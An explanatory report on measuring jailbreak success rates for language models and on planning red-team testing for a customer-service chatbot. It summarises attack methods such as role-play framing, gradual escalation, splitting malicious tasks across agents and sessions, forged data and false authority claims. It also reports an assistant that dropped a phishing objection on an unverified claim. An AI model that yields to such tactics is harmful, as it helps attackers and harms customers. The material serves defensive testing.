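Expressing the success rate as a function of cost resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose an attacker pays $2 per attempt against two hypothetical models. For every goal, each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success on the older model and a 1% chance on the newer one. An attacker who continues until an attempt succeeds pays an average of $20 per goal on the older model and $200 on the newer one.

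| Attempts per goal | Maximum spend | ASR, older model | ASR, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | $20 | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | $200 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 1,000 | $2,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The cost of a jailbreak has risen tenfold. A tester with $20 per goal would report a dramatic improvement, while a tester with $2,000 would report that both models fail every time. Zhang and colleagues had a small budget, so their test belongs near the top of this table. AISI's statement that it has broken every system belongs closer to the bottom row, and its expert times measure how much effort its testers needed to succeed.

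Which row matters depends on the attacker. A tenfold increase will stop many curious or impatient people, but probably not a well-funded group that needs to succeed only once. AISI argues that even a delay is useful because it gives society time to prepare before dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available.

The example leaves out the cost of developing an attack, which attackers can share. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work would cost $1,400. If 100 people used the resulting jailbreak before the model's developer blocked it, the development cost would be $14 each. Expert time therefore measures how hard a jailbreak is to develop, but the cost per attacker also depends on how quickly the model's developer finds and fixes it.

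*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a 2026 study that tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, found that the most advanced jailbreaks barely reduced the performance of the most capable models. The small Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its performance on average. An attacker who makes the extra effort to use an advanced jailbreak on a highly capable model can therefore still get nearly everything the model can do.

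### The best vendor and the rest

An improvement at one company doesn't have to spread to the others. With the combined attack, Zhang and colleagues measured these success rates on closed models:

| Model | ASR, combined attack |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.5% |
| GPT-5 | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% |
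| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.2% |

Newer models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. Gemini 3 Flash is much newer than GPT-4o and did no better. Among open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout's jailbreak success rate was 89.9%, about the same as the older Llama 3 70B's 88.7%. In Cisco's test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had slightly higher multi-turn rates than GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, though the differences could be due to chance. Cisco also found that one reasoning setting halved a model's rate. Davies found that experts needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak one vendor's latest model and five hours for another's, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found a more than hundredfold gap in cost.

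AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attack and found that the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). It attributes the progress mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. If that is right, resistance won't rise automatically as models become more capable, and it could fall if a company puts less effort into it.

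An average can also understate how often the strongest attack succeeds. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the multi-agent attack achieved 3.1% of the goals, the combined attack 24.5% and gradual escalation 30.8%. The average is 19.5%, but an attacker who knows these results will use gradual escalation. A tester who had tried only the multi-agent attack would have concluded that the model was almost impossible to jailbreak.

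The right comparison depends on who is asking. A company that has chosen one vendor needs the results for that vendor's model and settings. A government worried about misuse has to consider the weakest capable model on the market, since an attacker can switch to it. Open-weight models make the government's problem worse, because users can remove the safety training and the developer can't patch copies people have already downloaded.

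### A test that would settle it

The existing evidence mixes two changes: models get better defences, and attackers get better attacks. To separate them, a tester would need to run new attackers on old models as well as new ones. Here are some invented results, all with the same budget, goals and judge:

| Target | Attackers of 2026 | New attackers of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Model of 2026 | 60% | 90% |
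| Model of 2028 | 35% | 55% |

Attackers in 2028 succeed against the newer model 55% of the time, compared with 90% against the older one, so the defences have improved. But they do almost as well against the newer model as attackers in 2026 did against the older one (55% and 60%), so users are hardly safer. A tester who reran only the 2026 attacks would see the success rate fall from 60% to 35% and overestimate the benefit to users.

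Each year's attackers would have to be new to the developers and free to adapt to each target. The tester should also set several budgets in advance, covering messages, money and expert hours, and report the success rate at each one. The same open-weight judge should score every generation of models, with people checking a sample of its verdicts on each target. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 40% to 30%, the tester would need about 350 goals per model, more than twice as many as Zhang and colleagues used.

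If new attackers could restore the old success rate at the old budget with every model generation, falling rates would mostly reflect patches for known attacks. Patching would not explain the decline if even attackers the developer had never seen needed a larger budget to break each new generation, whether or not they would still succeed with an unlimited one. Each vendor's results would need to be tracked separately, since one vendor could improve while another did not.

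The main practical obstacle to comparing old and new models is that companies retire the old ones, as they have with Claude 2 and several versions of GPT-4. Developers would have to keep those versions available to researchers, along with the filters that surrounded them. OpenAI's multi-turn test already uses held-out attackers and reports results by number of attempts, but only OpenAI can run it.

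## What does a model's success rate say about a company's own application?

A published success rate can help a company choose a model, but it doesn't predict how often the company's own application will fail, because the model is only one part of that application. For example, an online retailer building a customer-service chatbot might write instructions for the model, connect it to help pages and order records, let it issue refunds, add a filter and keep logs. Each addition changes what an attacker can try and what happens if the attempt works.

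The harms are different too. HarmBench's requests concern subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. The retailer is more likely to worry that the chatbot will reveal another customer's address, promise a discount that doesn't exist, issue a refund against the rules, or give medical, financial or other regulated advice. A developer can train a model to refuse help with chemical weapons in almost any setting, but whether a customer should get a refund depends on the retailer's own rules and records. A model could therefore refuse every HarmBench request and still give refunds to anyone who keeps asking.

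Some of these failures can happen without an attacker, and a jailbreak rate doesn't count the ones that users trigger by accident. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which plays ordinary users as well as attackers. They argue that harmful content is probably worse when a well-meaning user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it.

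### What each addition can change

Every part that the retailer adds can lower the risk or raise it:

| Addition | How it can lower the risk | How it can raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Limit the chatbot to orders and deliveries | Push it to please customers, or contain secrets that it can reveal |
| Documents | Give it the correct refund policy to quote | Carry hostile instructions or private data |
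| Tools | Check identity and eligibility in ordinary software | Turn a bad reply into a payment or a data leak |
| Filters | Block attacks and harmful replies | Block legitimate customers, or give staff false confidence |
| Logs | Help staff find attacks and ban accounts | Create another store of customer data to protect |

Giving a model documents can affect its safety in both directions. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared eleven models with and without retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Retrieval could make models less safe, and even a safe model with safe documents sometimes produced unsafe replies. However, some existing red-teaming methods worked less well on models with retrieval.

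To separate the possible causes, Indira Saravanan (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tests each model with no documents, with a document that answers the harmful request, with related documents that don't answer it, and with random harmless ones. Across five open-source models, a model that was safe without documents wasn't necessarily safe with them. Even harmless documents led some models to give unsafe replies. The retailer therefore can't assume its help pages leave the model's refusals unchanged, although these results don't show how large the effect would be on a commercial model.

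Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attack on a model may not work on the finished product, and that a test of the model alone can miss weaknesses in the software around it. In one of their cases, an AI video service used an outdated component. An attacker could upload a specially made file and potentially reach the service's internal systems without jailbreaking the model.

### An illustrative estimate

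It is tempting to turn a published rate into a number of incidents. Suppose the retailer's chatbot handles $V$ conversations a month, a share $h$ of them are hostile, a share $s$ of the hostile ones succeed against the model, and a filter catches a share $c$ of those successes. The expected number that get through is

$$E = V \times h \times s \times (1-c).$$

If an application handles a million conversations a month and one in a thousand is hostile, it gets 1,000 hostile conversations a month. If 16% of those succeed, that makes 160. If the filter catches four fifths of the 160, 32 a month remain.

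The 16% is Claude Opus 4.6's multi-turn rate in Cisco's test, and the other inputs are invented. The retailer knows only $V$. Reasonable people could choose very different values for the rest:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile conversations | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Successes against the model | 5% | 16% | 40% |
| Successes that the filter catches | 95% | 80% | 50% |
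| Successes left per month | 0.25 | 32 | 2,000 |

The result ranges from one incident every four months to 2,000 a month.

The hostile share is hard to measure even after launch. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate conversations will flag about 10,000 of them, ten times the number of hostile conversations in the middle column. People would have to read a sample to estimate the real share. Published tests can't provide that estimate either, and Conley and Chang warn against treating their results as a measure of real-world prevalence.

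The 16% is also a rate per attack, but the formula requires a rate per conversation. If the roughly 4.8 attacks in each of Cisco's conversations were independent, 16% per attack would mean about 57% per conversation, and the estimate would rise from 32 to about 114. The attacks probably aren't independent, so the right figure may be lower. Real attackers may also be less skilled or more patient than Cisco's attack program.

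Even an exact value for $s$ would not measure the incidents that the retailer cares about. Cisco counted some replies as successes that would do the retailer no harm, and it didn't test the retailer's refund rules or customer records. The number of incidents that matter to the retailer could therefore be higher or lower than 32.

### When the model and the filter fail together

The filter's 80% catch rate has to apply to attacks that succeed against the model. A vendor may instead quote a rate for all attacks, including many that the model would have refused anyway.

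For example, suppose a filter stops 800 of the 1,000 hostile conversations. These include 720 of the 840 that the model would have resisted, but only 80 of the 160 that would have succeeded. The filter stops 80% of hostile conversations overall, but 80 successful ones still get through, rather than the 32 that would if it also stopped 80% of those.

The model and the filter often have the same weakness. A fictional framing that gets a harmful request past the model may also get it past the filter, especially if their developers trained them on similar examples. An attacker who can see which messages get through will also keep using the ones that get past both.

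*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* is by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells protection for AI systems. By March 2025 Unit 42 had tested the built-in filters of three cloud platforms at their strictest settings, with the same model behind each. The model itself refused 109 of 123 single-turn jailbreak prompts. With the input filters switched off, the platforms' output filters caught the responses to 9, 13 and 8 of the remaining 14.

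Those catch rates would leave about 57, 11 and 69 incidents a month from the estimated 160 successes. But the rates are imprecise because they come from only 14 prompts. The 95% interval for 8 out of 14 runs from about 33% to 79%.

Role-play accounted for 42 of the 51 attacks that Unit 42 lists as missed by the first platform's input filter, and for all six that got past both the model and the third platform's output filter. This is consistent with a common weakness, but Unit 42 doesn't say what share of all 123 prompts used role-play.

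In another of its results, by contrast, the first input filter and the model may have failed almost independently. Of the 51 attacks that the filter missed, five produced harmful answers for the user. That is about 10%, close to the 11% of all 123 prompts that the model failed to refuse. The retailer would have to measure how much these failures overlap on its own system, by running attacks with the filter off and then checking how many of the successful ones the filter catches.

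### One serious success

A count of 32 successes a month gives each one equal weight. Suppose 30 are offensive replies that cost the retailer $100 each in complaints, and two are wrongful refunds of $500 each, for a total of $4,000 a month. A leak of customer records that costs $1 million and happens once every two years would add only 0.04 incidents a month to the count, but it would add an average of about $42,000 a month to the cost, over 90% of the new total.

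The average can also hide bursts of successful attacks. One person who finds a way to get refunds can repeat it or post it online, so the retailer might see no cases for months and then hundreds in a weekend.

The severity of a jailbreak depends heavily on what data and tools the chatbot can access. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend assuming that a model given untrusted input can produce any output and will reveal any private information in that input. Under this assumption, the safest design retrieves only the logged-in customer's records. Similarly, a refund tool can enforce a $50 limit and send larger requests to an employee. Both measures limit what a successful jailbreak can do without changing the model's jailbreak rate.

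A company can also plan a better test by starting with the possible consequences and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause them, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do. The retailer would start with "a stranger obtains a customer's address" and look for every route to it, including routes that don't involve the model.

### Tests of 17 live products

Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* is one of the larger tests of finished applications. The team attacked 17 consumer products through their websites, using each product's default model. Unit 42 doesn't name the products, and the results describe them as of November 10, 2024.

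People ran the attacks and judged the replies by hand. They used six single-turn and two multi-turn strategies for each of eight goals, with five prompts per strategy and five repetitions of each prompt. That makes 2,550 single-turn and 850 multi-turn attempts per goal across the 17 products.

| Goal | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content (range over five goals) | 20.7–28.3% | 39.5–54.6% |
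| Revealing the system prompt | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Revealing training data | 0.4% | 0% |
| Revealing personal data | 0% | 0% |

Every product Unit 42 tested was vulnerable to some kind of jailbreak, though Unit 42 had expected the companies to add strong protection beyond the model's own training. It didn't run the same attacks on the underlying models, so the results can't show how much protection the companies added.

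The advantage of multi-turn attacks for harmful content is less clear than it appears in the table. Unit 42 compared the two multi-turn strategies it had found most effective with a wide range of single-turn ones, some of which rarely worked any more, and acknowledges that this may bias the comparison. The best single-turn strategy, which wrapped the request in a story, succeeded between 52.1% and 73.9% of the time, depending on the goal. The two multi-turn strategies averaged 43.2% and 45.9%. A company that read only the averages might spend its whole testing budget on multi-turn attacks and miss a simpler attack that works better.

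A low average rate for data leaks can also hide a high rate for one product. The 0.4% for training data came entirely from one strategy, which succeeded in 2.4% of its 425 attempts, or about ten times. Unit 42 found only one product still vulnerable to it. If all ten successes came from that product, which received 25 of the attempts, its own rate was about 40%.

These were also general chat and writing products. A customer-service chatbot with access to order records can reach much more personal data, so the retailer can't take the 0% as evidence that its records are safe.

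### Attacks split across sessions

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence team, published an analysis of logs that attackers had left on computers running AI coding assistants. The logs contained the attackers' prompts, and most of the methods were simple. Many attackers just claimed to have permission, and some split a risky task across several sessions and files so that each part looked harmless.

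*Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the clearest example, an automated toolkit that divided its work among more than a dozen AI agents. No agent had the full objective, and no individual task looked like a complete attack.

Refusals sometimes came too late. In one log, the assistant began to object to an attack tool only after it had built a basic version. After a refusal, another attacker switched to a model without restrictions.

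The logs can't be used to calculate a success rate because Talos could study only attackers who had left their logs behind, and it doesn't give the total number of attempts. Talos also found cases in which a model responded with repeated requests for proof of authorisation. Coding assistants can write and run software, which most customer-service chatbots can't.

An attacker might gather information from a retailer's chatbot over several conversations. One conversation might confirm that a customer has an account, and another might reveal a delivery date. If an employee on the phone then accepts the two facts as proof of identity, the attacker has succeeded. A test confined to one conversation will miss this attack, and a judge that scores each conversation separately may record two failed attacks.

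Testers can set a goal, allow several sessions and accounts, and judge everything the attacker has collected at the end. They should also check whether the retailer's monitoring connects the sessions. The same test can include false claims of identity or permission. In one of the Talos logs, an assistant described a bulk-email operation as close to phishing, then withdrew the objection when the user claimed, without proof, that the recipients were his own users. A chatbot that decides who may see an order should rely on a login, whatever the customer claims in the conversation.

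### What a filter blocks by mistake

A test of a filter also has to include legitimate conversations. In its comparison of cloud platforms, Unit 42 sent 1,000 harmless prompts through each set of filters. The last two columns below apply the input filters' results to the retailer's million conversations, assuming that each has one message and that 1,000 are hostile.

| Platform | Attacks blocked, of 123 | Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 | Hostile conversations blocked per month | Legitimate conversations blocked per month |
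|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 1 | About 530 | About 1,000 |
| 2 | 112 | 6 | About 910 | About 6,000 |
| 3 | 114 | 131 | About 930 | About 131,000 |

In this test, the third platform's stricter filter blocked only two more attacks than the second platform's, but 125 more harmless prompts. Even with the second platform, only about 13% of blocked conversations would be hostile, because legitimate customers vastly outnumber attackers.

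Longer conversations make over-blocking worse. If a filter has an independent 0.6% chance of blocking each harmless message, it will interrupt about 3% of five-message conversations, or nearly 30,000 a month. If each interrupted customer phones instead and a call costs $5, the retailer pays almost $150,000 a month. It might still accept that cost to prevent a serious leak, but not to prevent a few rude replies.

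The retailer can't simply adopt Unit 42's rates. Of the 131 harmless prompts that the third platform blocked, 95 were mathematics questions and 25 were requests to review code, and few of the retailer's customers would send either kind. Its own difficult cases might be questions about kitchen knives, rat poison or fireworks, or complaints from furious customers. The best test material is a sample of real past conversations with personal details removed, plus extra examples of these difficult cases.

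The sample has to be fairly large, because even if none of 1,000 independent legitimate conversations were blocked, the true block rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 customers a month.

### What a published rate is good for

Published rates are most useful for ruling out weak candidates. Conley and Chang consider a model's overall rate necessary for a "coarse ranking" but also want results by strategy before anyone makes a decision. If the retailer replaced the 16% in its estimate with Gemini 3 Pro's 73.35%, the estimate would rise from 32 incidents to about 147. Neither number is reliable, but their ratio doesn't depend on the unknown share of hostile conversations. The ratio holds only if the filter catches the same share of successful jailbreaks on both models. A gap this large, unlike one of two or three points, is a good reason to prefer the model with the lower rate.

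They also suggest manually reviewing any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points, which would apply to eight of the 15 models they tested. This is a questionable way to shortlist models because it flags Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate in the test, but not Claude Opus 4.6, whose multi-turn rate was twice as high. A buyer worried about multi-turn attacks should look at the multi-turn rate first.

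A published comparison can also identify settings worth testing, such as the reasoning mode that halved Grok's multi-turn jailbreak success rate. The attacks that worked best on a model are a sensible place to start when testing an application built on it.

The retailer also needs to test the deployed system. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) distinguishes testing the model from testing the whole system, from its conception to its retirement. Chang and colleagues measured models alone, but they also recommend red-teaming in the context of the intended business use. For the retailer, this means testing a copy of the chatbot with the real instructions, documents, filters and permissions, but with invented customers and payments.

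The tester should then judge success by both the chatbot's reply and what its tools did. If the chatbot writes that it has issued a refund but the payment tool rejected it, the retailer has made a false promise but has not yet lost money. If the chatbot refuses after the tool has paid the refund, a judge that reads only the conversation will record a successful defence.

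## When and how should an organisation test its AI systems?

A measured attack success rate may no longer be accurate after the provider updates the model or the organisation connects a new tool. The organisation should therefore test each change before releasing it, run a small automated check every day to catch changes it doesn't know about, and have people attack the whole system a few times a year.

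### Calendar, event and continuous testing

A company can test once a quarter or on other fixed dates, test whenever something relevant changes, or have a program run a few attacks every day.

If a company tests at regular intervals, a fault is equally likely to appear at any moment, and the next test always finds it, then a fault goes undetected for half the interval on average. That is six and a half weeks with quarterly tests, 26 weeks with yearly tests, and 12 hours with daily tests. With quarterly tests, a fault that allows one wrongful refund a day would lead to about 45 wrongful refunds on average before it was found.

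Real tests miss things. If each test has an independent chance $d$ of finding the fault, the average delay is

$$T\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

A quarterly test with a 50% chance of finding a given fault leaves it in place for 19.5 weeks on average, while a weekly test with a 20% chance leaves it for 4.5 weeks. A weaker test run more often can therefore find faults sooner, but only if each run has an independent chance of finding them. A fixed script that lacks the right attack will miss the fault every week.

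Most faults probably appear when something changes, so a test before release can find them before any customer does. Event testing is therefore the best choice for changes the company controls. It fails when nobody tells the testers about a change, which is why the daily check is needed. Fixed dates still suit manual exercises, because attackers learn new methods even when the application stays the same, and the company needs to book skilled testers in advance.

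### Events that should trigger a test

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) say in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft, that even minor changes should be tested. They warn that it can be difficult or impossible to predict the effect of changing a model without making the change and testing the result. They also recommend version control for hardware, software, settings and training data. A company that stores each test result with the exact configuration can later work out which change made the jailbreak success rate jump.

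These events should trigger a test:

- A new model version, including a smaller model from the same family. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini had very different multi-turn rates in Cisco's test.
- Changed instructions, even if the change only affects tone. An instruction to please customers can make refusals rarer.
- A new tool or data source, since it changes what a successful attack can do as well as how likely one is.
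- A changed filter or reasoning setting. For a filter, the test has to include legitimate conversations.
- An incident. The testers should reproduce it and then look for variations that also work.
- A newly published attack, which the company should run against the live version even though nothing in the application has changed.

Running the same automated test on every change is simpler than deciding which edits are small enough to exempt, because an edit's effect is hard to predict. The organisation can save extra human testing for changes that give the application access to more money or data, or more authority.

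### Updates that nobody announces

A provider can change how a system behaves even when the company's own code stays the same. If the company requests a model by a general name, it gets whichever snapshot that name currently points to, and the provider can point the name to a newer one. The company can avoid this by pinning the version, which means requesting a specific snapshot by its full name.

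Pinning a model snapshot gives the company time to test a replacement, but it will still need one because providers retire old snapshots. Anthropic, for example, retired Claude 2 after six months' notice. The provider may also change the filters around a pinned model. An update that blocks a new attack makes customers safer, but it might also block some of their ordinary users.

A small daily test covers what pinning can't. Suppose a program holds 50 attack conversations a day with the live application, using dummy accounts, and about 10% normally succeed. The company investigates if 12 or more succeed in one day. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about once a year. The binomial distribution gives these results after an update that makes the application easier to attack:

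| New success rate | Chance of an alarm each day | Average time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6% | 16 days |
| 20% | 29% | 3 to 4 days |
| 30% | 86% | About a day |

The daily test catches large changes quickly but takes longer to catch small ones. To find smaller changes sooner, the company can also pool two weeks of results and compare those 700 conversations with an earlier 700.

The tester's tools can change too. If the judge is a commercial model and its provider updates it, the measured success rate may change even though the application hasn't. An inexpensive check is to have the judge rescore the same few hundred stored replies each month. If the verdicts shift by more than their usual variation, the judge has changed.

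### What people and programs each miss

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's AI red team began in 2018 and had completed over 80 operations by October 2024. As the company released more products and added images, audio and tools to them, manual testing alone became impractical. So the team built PyRIT, a free toolkit that generates variations of an attack, runs multi-turn strategies and scores the replies.

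Automation lets testers cover more kinds of attack and repeat each one enough times to estimate how often it causes a failure. A person who tries an attack 20 times has only an 18% chance of seeing a failure that happens 1% of the time. People also get tired and can't repeat a conversation exactly after every release, so they are poorly suited to regression testing.

Automated tests mostly find variations on failures that somebody has already thought of. In one Microsoft operation, testers combined several weaknesses, first to discover the system's internal functions and eventually to reach private user data. Separate scripted conversations would probably have missed that route. The team also found that simple methods often work at least as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, so an in-house tester without a research background can still be useful.

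Bullwinkel and colleagues trust judge models with simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less so in specialised fields like medicine and cybersecurity, where they have relied on experts. They also have people assess how chatbots respond to users in distress. For a refund assistant, software can check whether the payment tool issued a refund that broke the rules, and will do so better than a person reading the conversation. A person still has to decide whether a vague reply amounted to a promise, or whether the assistant treated a bereaved customer badly.

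The paper recommends repeated rounds of attacking and fixing, partly because a fix can introduce a new risk. Microsoft used this approach on its Phi-3 models. The paper doesn't recommend a test interval. It describes experience rather than an experiment, and it doesn't count the failures that people found and PyRIT missed, so a company can't use it to decide how to divide its budget.

Human red-teaming exercises can also give false comfort. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed cases from industry and the research literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, and argued that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". An annual exercise fits that description if nobody has to fix the problems it finds.

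### How many conversations are enough?

To find out whether a new version is worse than the old one, the tester compares two success rates. Let $p_1$ be the old rate, $p_2$ the new rate that the test should be able to detect, and $\bar{p}$ their average. The standard formula for the number of independent conversations per version is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

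The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting both apparent rises and apparent falls. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it detects a real rise of this size four times out of five.

| Old rate | New rate | Conversations per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | About 60 |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 10% | 15% | About 685 |
| 10% | 13% | About 1,775 |
| 2% | 5% | About 590 |

Detecting a rise in the jailbreak success rate from 10% to 15% between two versions of a system takes about 685 conversations with each version, or 1,370 in total. An organisation can reuse the old version's results if nothing else in the test has changed. Halving the rise it wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed.

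Whether repeated conversations about one goal count as independent depends on what the company wants to claim. Seven conversations on each of 100 goals are fine if it only wants to know whether those goals have become easier to achieve. If it wants to claim that the application has become easier to attack in general, it needs more goals, because its sample size is effectively 100.

The comparison also requires running the same test on both versions. Zhang and colleagues showed how much the attack budget and the judge can change a multi-turn success rate, so a regression test has to keep both constant, along with the goals and every setting of the target except the one the company means to change. But a test that never changes will become outdated. When the company adds new attacks, it should run them on the current version as well as the candidate. Otherwise, it will mistake the effect of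 a harder test for a weakness in the candidate.

An overall rate can also hide the one attack that matters. *APort Vault* (2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that make payments, and it counts the transfers that an agent carried out without permission. These are the results for the model alone at three of its difficulty levels:

| Kind of attack | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Forged data in the conversation | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
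| False claims of authority | 5 of 18,885 | 13 of 17,666 |
| Direct requests for a transfer | 1 of 13,188 | 3 of 12,730 |
| Prompt injection | 1 of 1,358 | 1 of 1,341 |
| Attempts to register new permissions | 2 of 210 | 1 of 204 |
| Information gathering | 0 of 812 | 0 of 789 |

Across these six kinds of attack, the multi-turn success rate was about 14 times the single-turn rate. But 112 of the 130 multi-turn successes came from one kind, in which a cluster of sessions used a forged receipt. Without that kind, the multi-turn rate was about twice the single-turn rate, and both were below 0.1%.

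A release test of 700 conversations in the same proportions would include only about 44 with forged data and would produce two successes on average. A tester who looked only at the total would probably dismiss them as noise. It is better to give each kind of attack the same number of conversations and report the results separately. The paper warns against generalising from one domain, but a refund assistant is close to that domain, since it also moves money after reading claims it can't always verify.

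### Are Cisco's thresholds any good?

Conley and Chang propose two thresholds for companies that deploy models. A company should hold a release for review if the attack success rate rises by more than 3 points for any of the three techniques or three types of content with the highest single-turn rates. It should also manually review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points.

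They chose a threshold of 3 points because it exceeds the widest margin of error for any model in their single-turn test, ±2.11 points for Nova Lite. That margin applies to one rate measured on 2,006 prompts. The margin for the difference between two such rates is about 1.4 times as wide, or ±3.0 points, so the threshold only just covers it.

Each of the six areas also contains only some of the 2,006 prompts. Suppose one has 100 prompts and a success rate of 27% that hasn't changed. Chance alone would produce a rise of more than 3 points about 29% of the time. With six independent areas of this size, the company would hold almost nine out of ten harmless releases. (The areas overlap, so the real share would be somewhat lower.)

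The rule works no better on Cisco's multi-turn data, which has about 466 attacks per model. At GPT-5.4's rate of 24.68%, an unchanged model would fail the 3-point test about 15% of the time if every attack were independent, and about a third of the time if each conversation counted as one trial.

Allowing a rise of up to 3 percentage points is too lenient for a model that resists jailbreaks well. GPT-5.4's single-turn jailbreak success rate could double from 2.74% to 5.48% and still pass, even though a rise that large would almost never happen by chance with 2,006 prompts.

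A 3-point threshold is reasonable if the sample is large enough. With 700 independent conversations per version and a normal attack success rate of 10%, it stops an unchanged version about 3% of the time and catches a rise to 15% about 86% of the time. Cisco presents its rules as needing no new tools, which may be true, but applying the 3-point rule to multi-turn attacks requires far more conversations than the roughly 97 Cisco held with each model.

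For smaller slices, Conley and Chang's advice is better than their threshold. They recommend treating a surprising result in a small sample as a hypothesis and repeating the test with more attacks.

The 15-point rule is for choosing a model, so a company needs it only when it considers a new one. Conley and Chang don't explain why they chose 15. GPT-5.2's gap of 18.8 points triggers a review and Claude Opus 4.6's gap of 12.6 doesn't. But if each conversation counts as one trial, both gaps have margins of error of at least 7 points, so either could be on the other side of 15. The rule would also pass a model whose jailbreak success rate rose from 1% to 15%.

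### What laws and standards require

Official texts rarely set an interval for testing AI systems, and the strictest duties fall on the developers of the largest models. Conventional security rules are more specific. PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, requires regular penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a company's systems. DORA, an EU regulation, requires certain financial firms to undergo tests that imitate real attacks.

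| Text | Whom it covers | What it asks for | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation, voluntarily | Evaluation of safety and security risks | Regularly, at an interval the organisation chooses |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Throughout the system's life, with no fixed interval |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model evaluation, including documented adversarial testing | No fixed interval |
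| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Independent audit of compliance with their safety framework | Every year from 2028 |
| PCI DSS | Businesses that handle card data | Penetration tests and vulnerability scans | Tests every 12 months and after significant changes, scans every three months |
| DORA | Selected EU financial firms | Penetration tests that imitate real attackers | At least every three years |

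NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile is also voluntary. Megas and colleagues treat red-teaming and joint tests with model and data suppliers as sources of improvements. Their entries on changes and security tests don't set a testing interval. A summary in the National Law Review advises companies to include AI-specific attacks in their risk assessments. NIST is reviewing comments on the draft, according to its *Cyber SI Profile*, a web page that uses the project's new name.

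The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 15, to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary customer-service assistant isn't usually high-risk under the Act. But a company that builds a high-risk application on someone else's model can count as the application's provider, which makes it responsible for complying with Article 15. Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and covers the company that developed the model.

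Illinois adopted its frontier AI law in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the law covers developers who train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and that the audit applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those larger developers must also review their safety framework every year and publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. The audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework and isn't a yearly jailbreak test. The law doesn't require a yearly jailbreak test from a retailer that uses the model either.

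Voluntary red-teaming guides from OWASP and Japan's AI Safety Institute both advise repeating the tests after release. Cisco criticises the NIST and EU texts for not specifying whether tests should be single-turn or multi-turn. The criticism is fair, because a company could satisfy a general call for adversarial testing with single-turn tests alone.

The testing rules in PCI DSS are the most useful template for a deployer, because they require a test at least every 12 months and after every significant change, and they require testers to check that fixes work. But 12 months is too long between tests for a chatbot that may change every few weeks.

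### A one-year schedule for a refund assistant

The following schedule is for the retailer's customer-service assistant. It assumes that the assistant can refund up to $50 without an employee's approval and that about 10% of attack conversations normally produce a minor failure, such as an offensive reply or a promise that the retailer won't keep. The sizes follow from the calculations above, while the prices and events are invented.

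| Test | When | Size | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily check | Every day, on the live assistant | 50 attack conversations | Security engineer |
| Release test | Before any change goes live | 700 attack conversations, 300 attempts at a wrongful refund, 300 at another customer's data, 1,000 legitimate conversations | Security engineer |
| In-house exercise | April, July and October | Two people for five days | Head of security |
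| Outside exercise | Before launch, then yearly | Four people for five days | Head of security |

The product manager decides whether to release, but only a senior manager outside the product team can approve a release that fails a threshold. The customer-service manager supplies the legitimate conversations and decides what counts as a wrongful refund. The 700 attack conversations cover seven kinds of attack, with 100 conversations for each. People read every conversation the judge flags.

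The retailer holds a release if any of these happens:

- The assistant issues one wrongful refund or reveals one customer's data.
- Minor failures rise by more than 3 points, which means at least 22 more successes in 700 conversations than the current version had.
- Minor failures exceed 15%. This is the only limit on them at launch, when there is no earlier version. It also prevents a series of releases from each getting 2 points worse and passing every time.
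- The filter blocks more than 10 of the 1,000 legitimate conversations.

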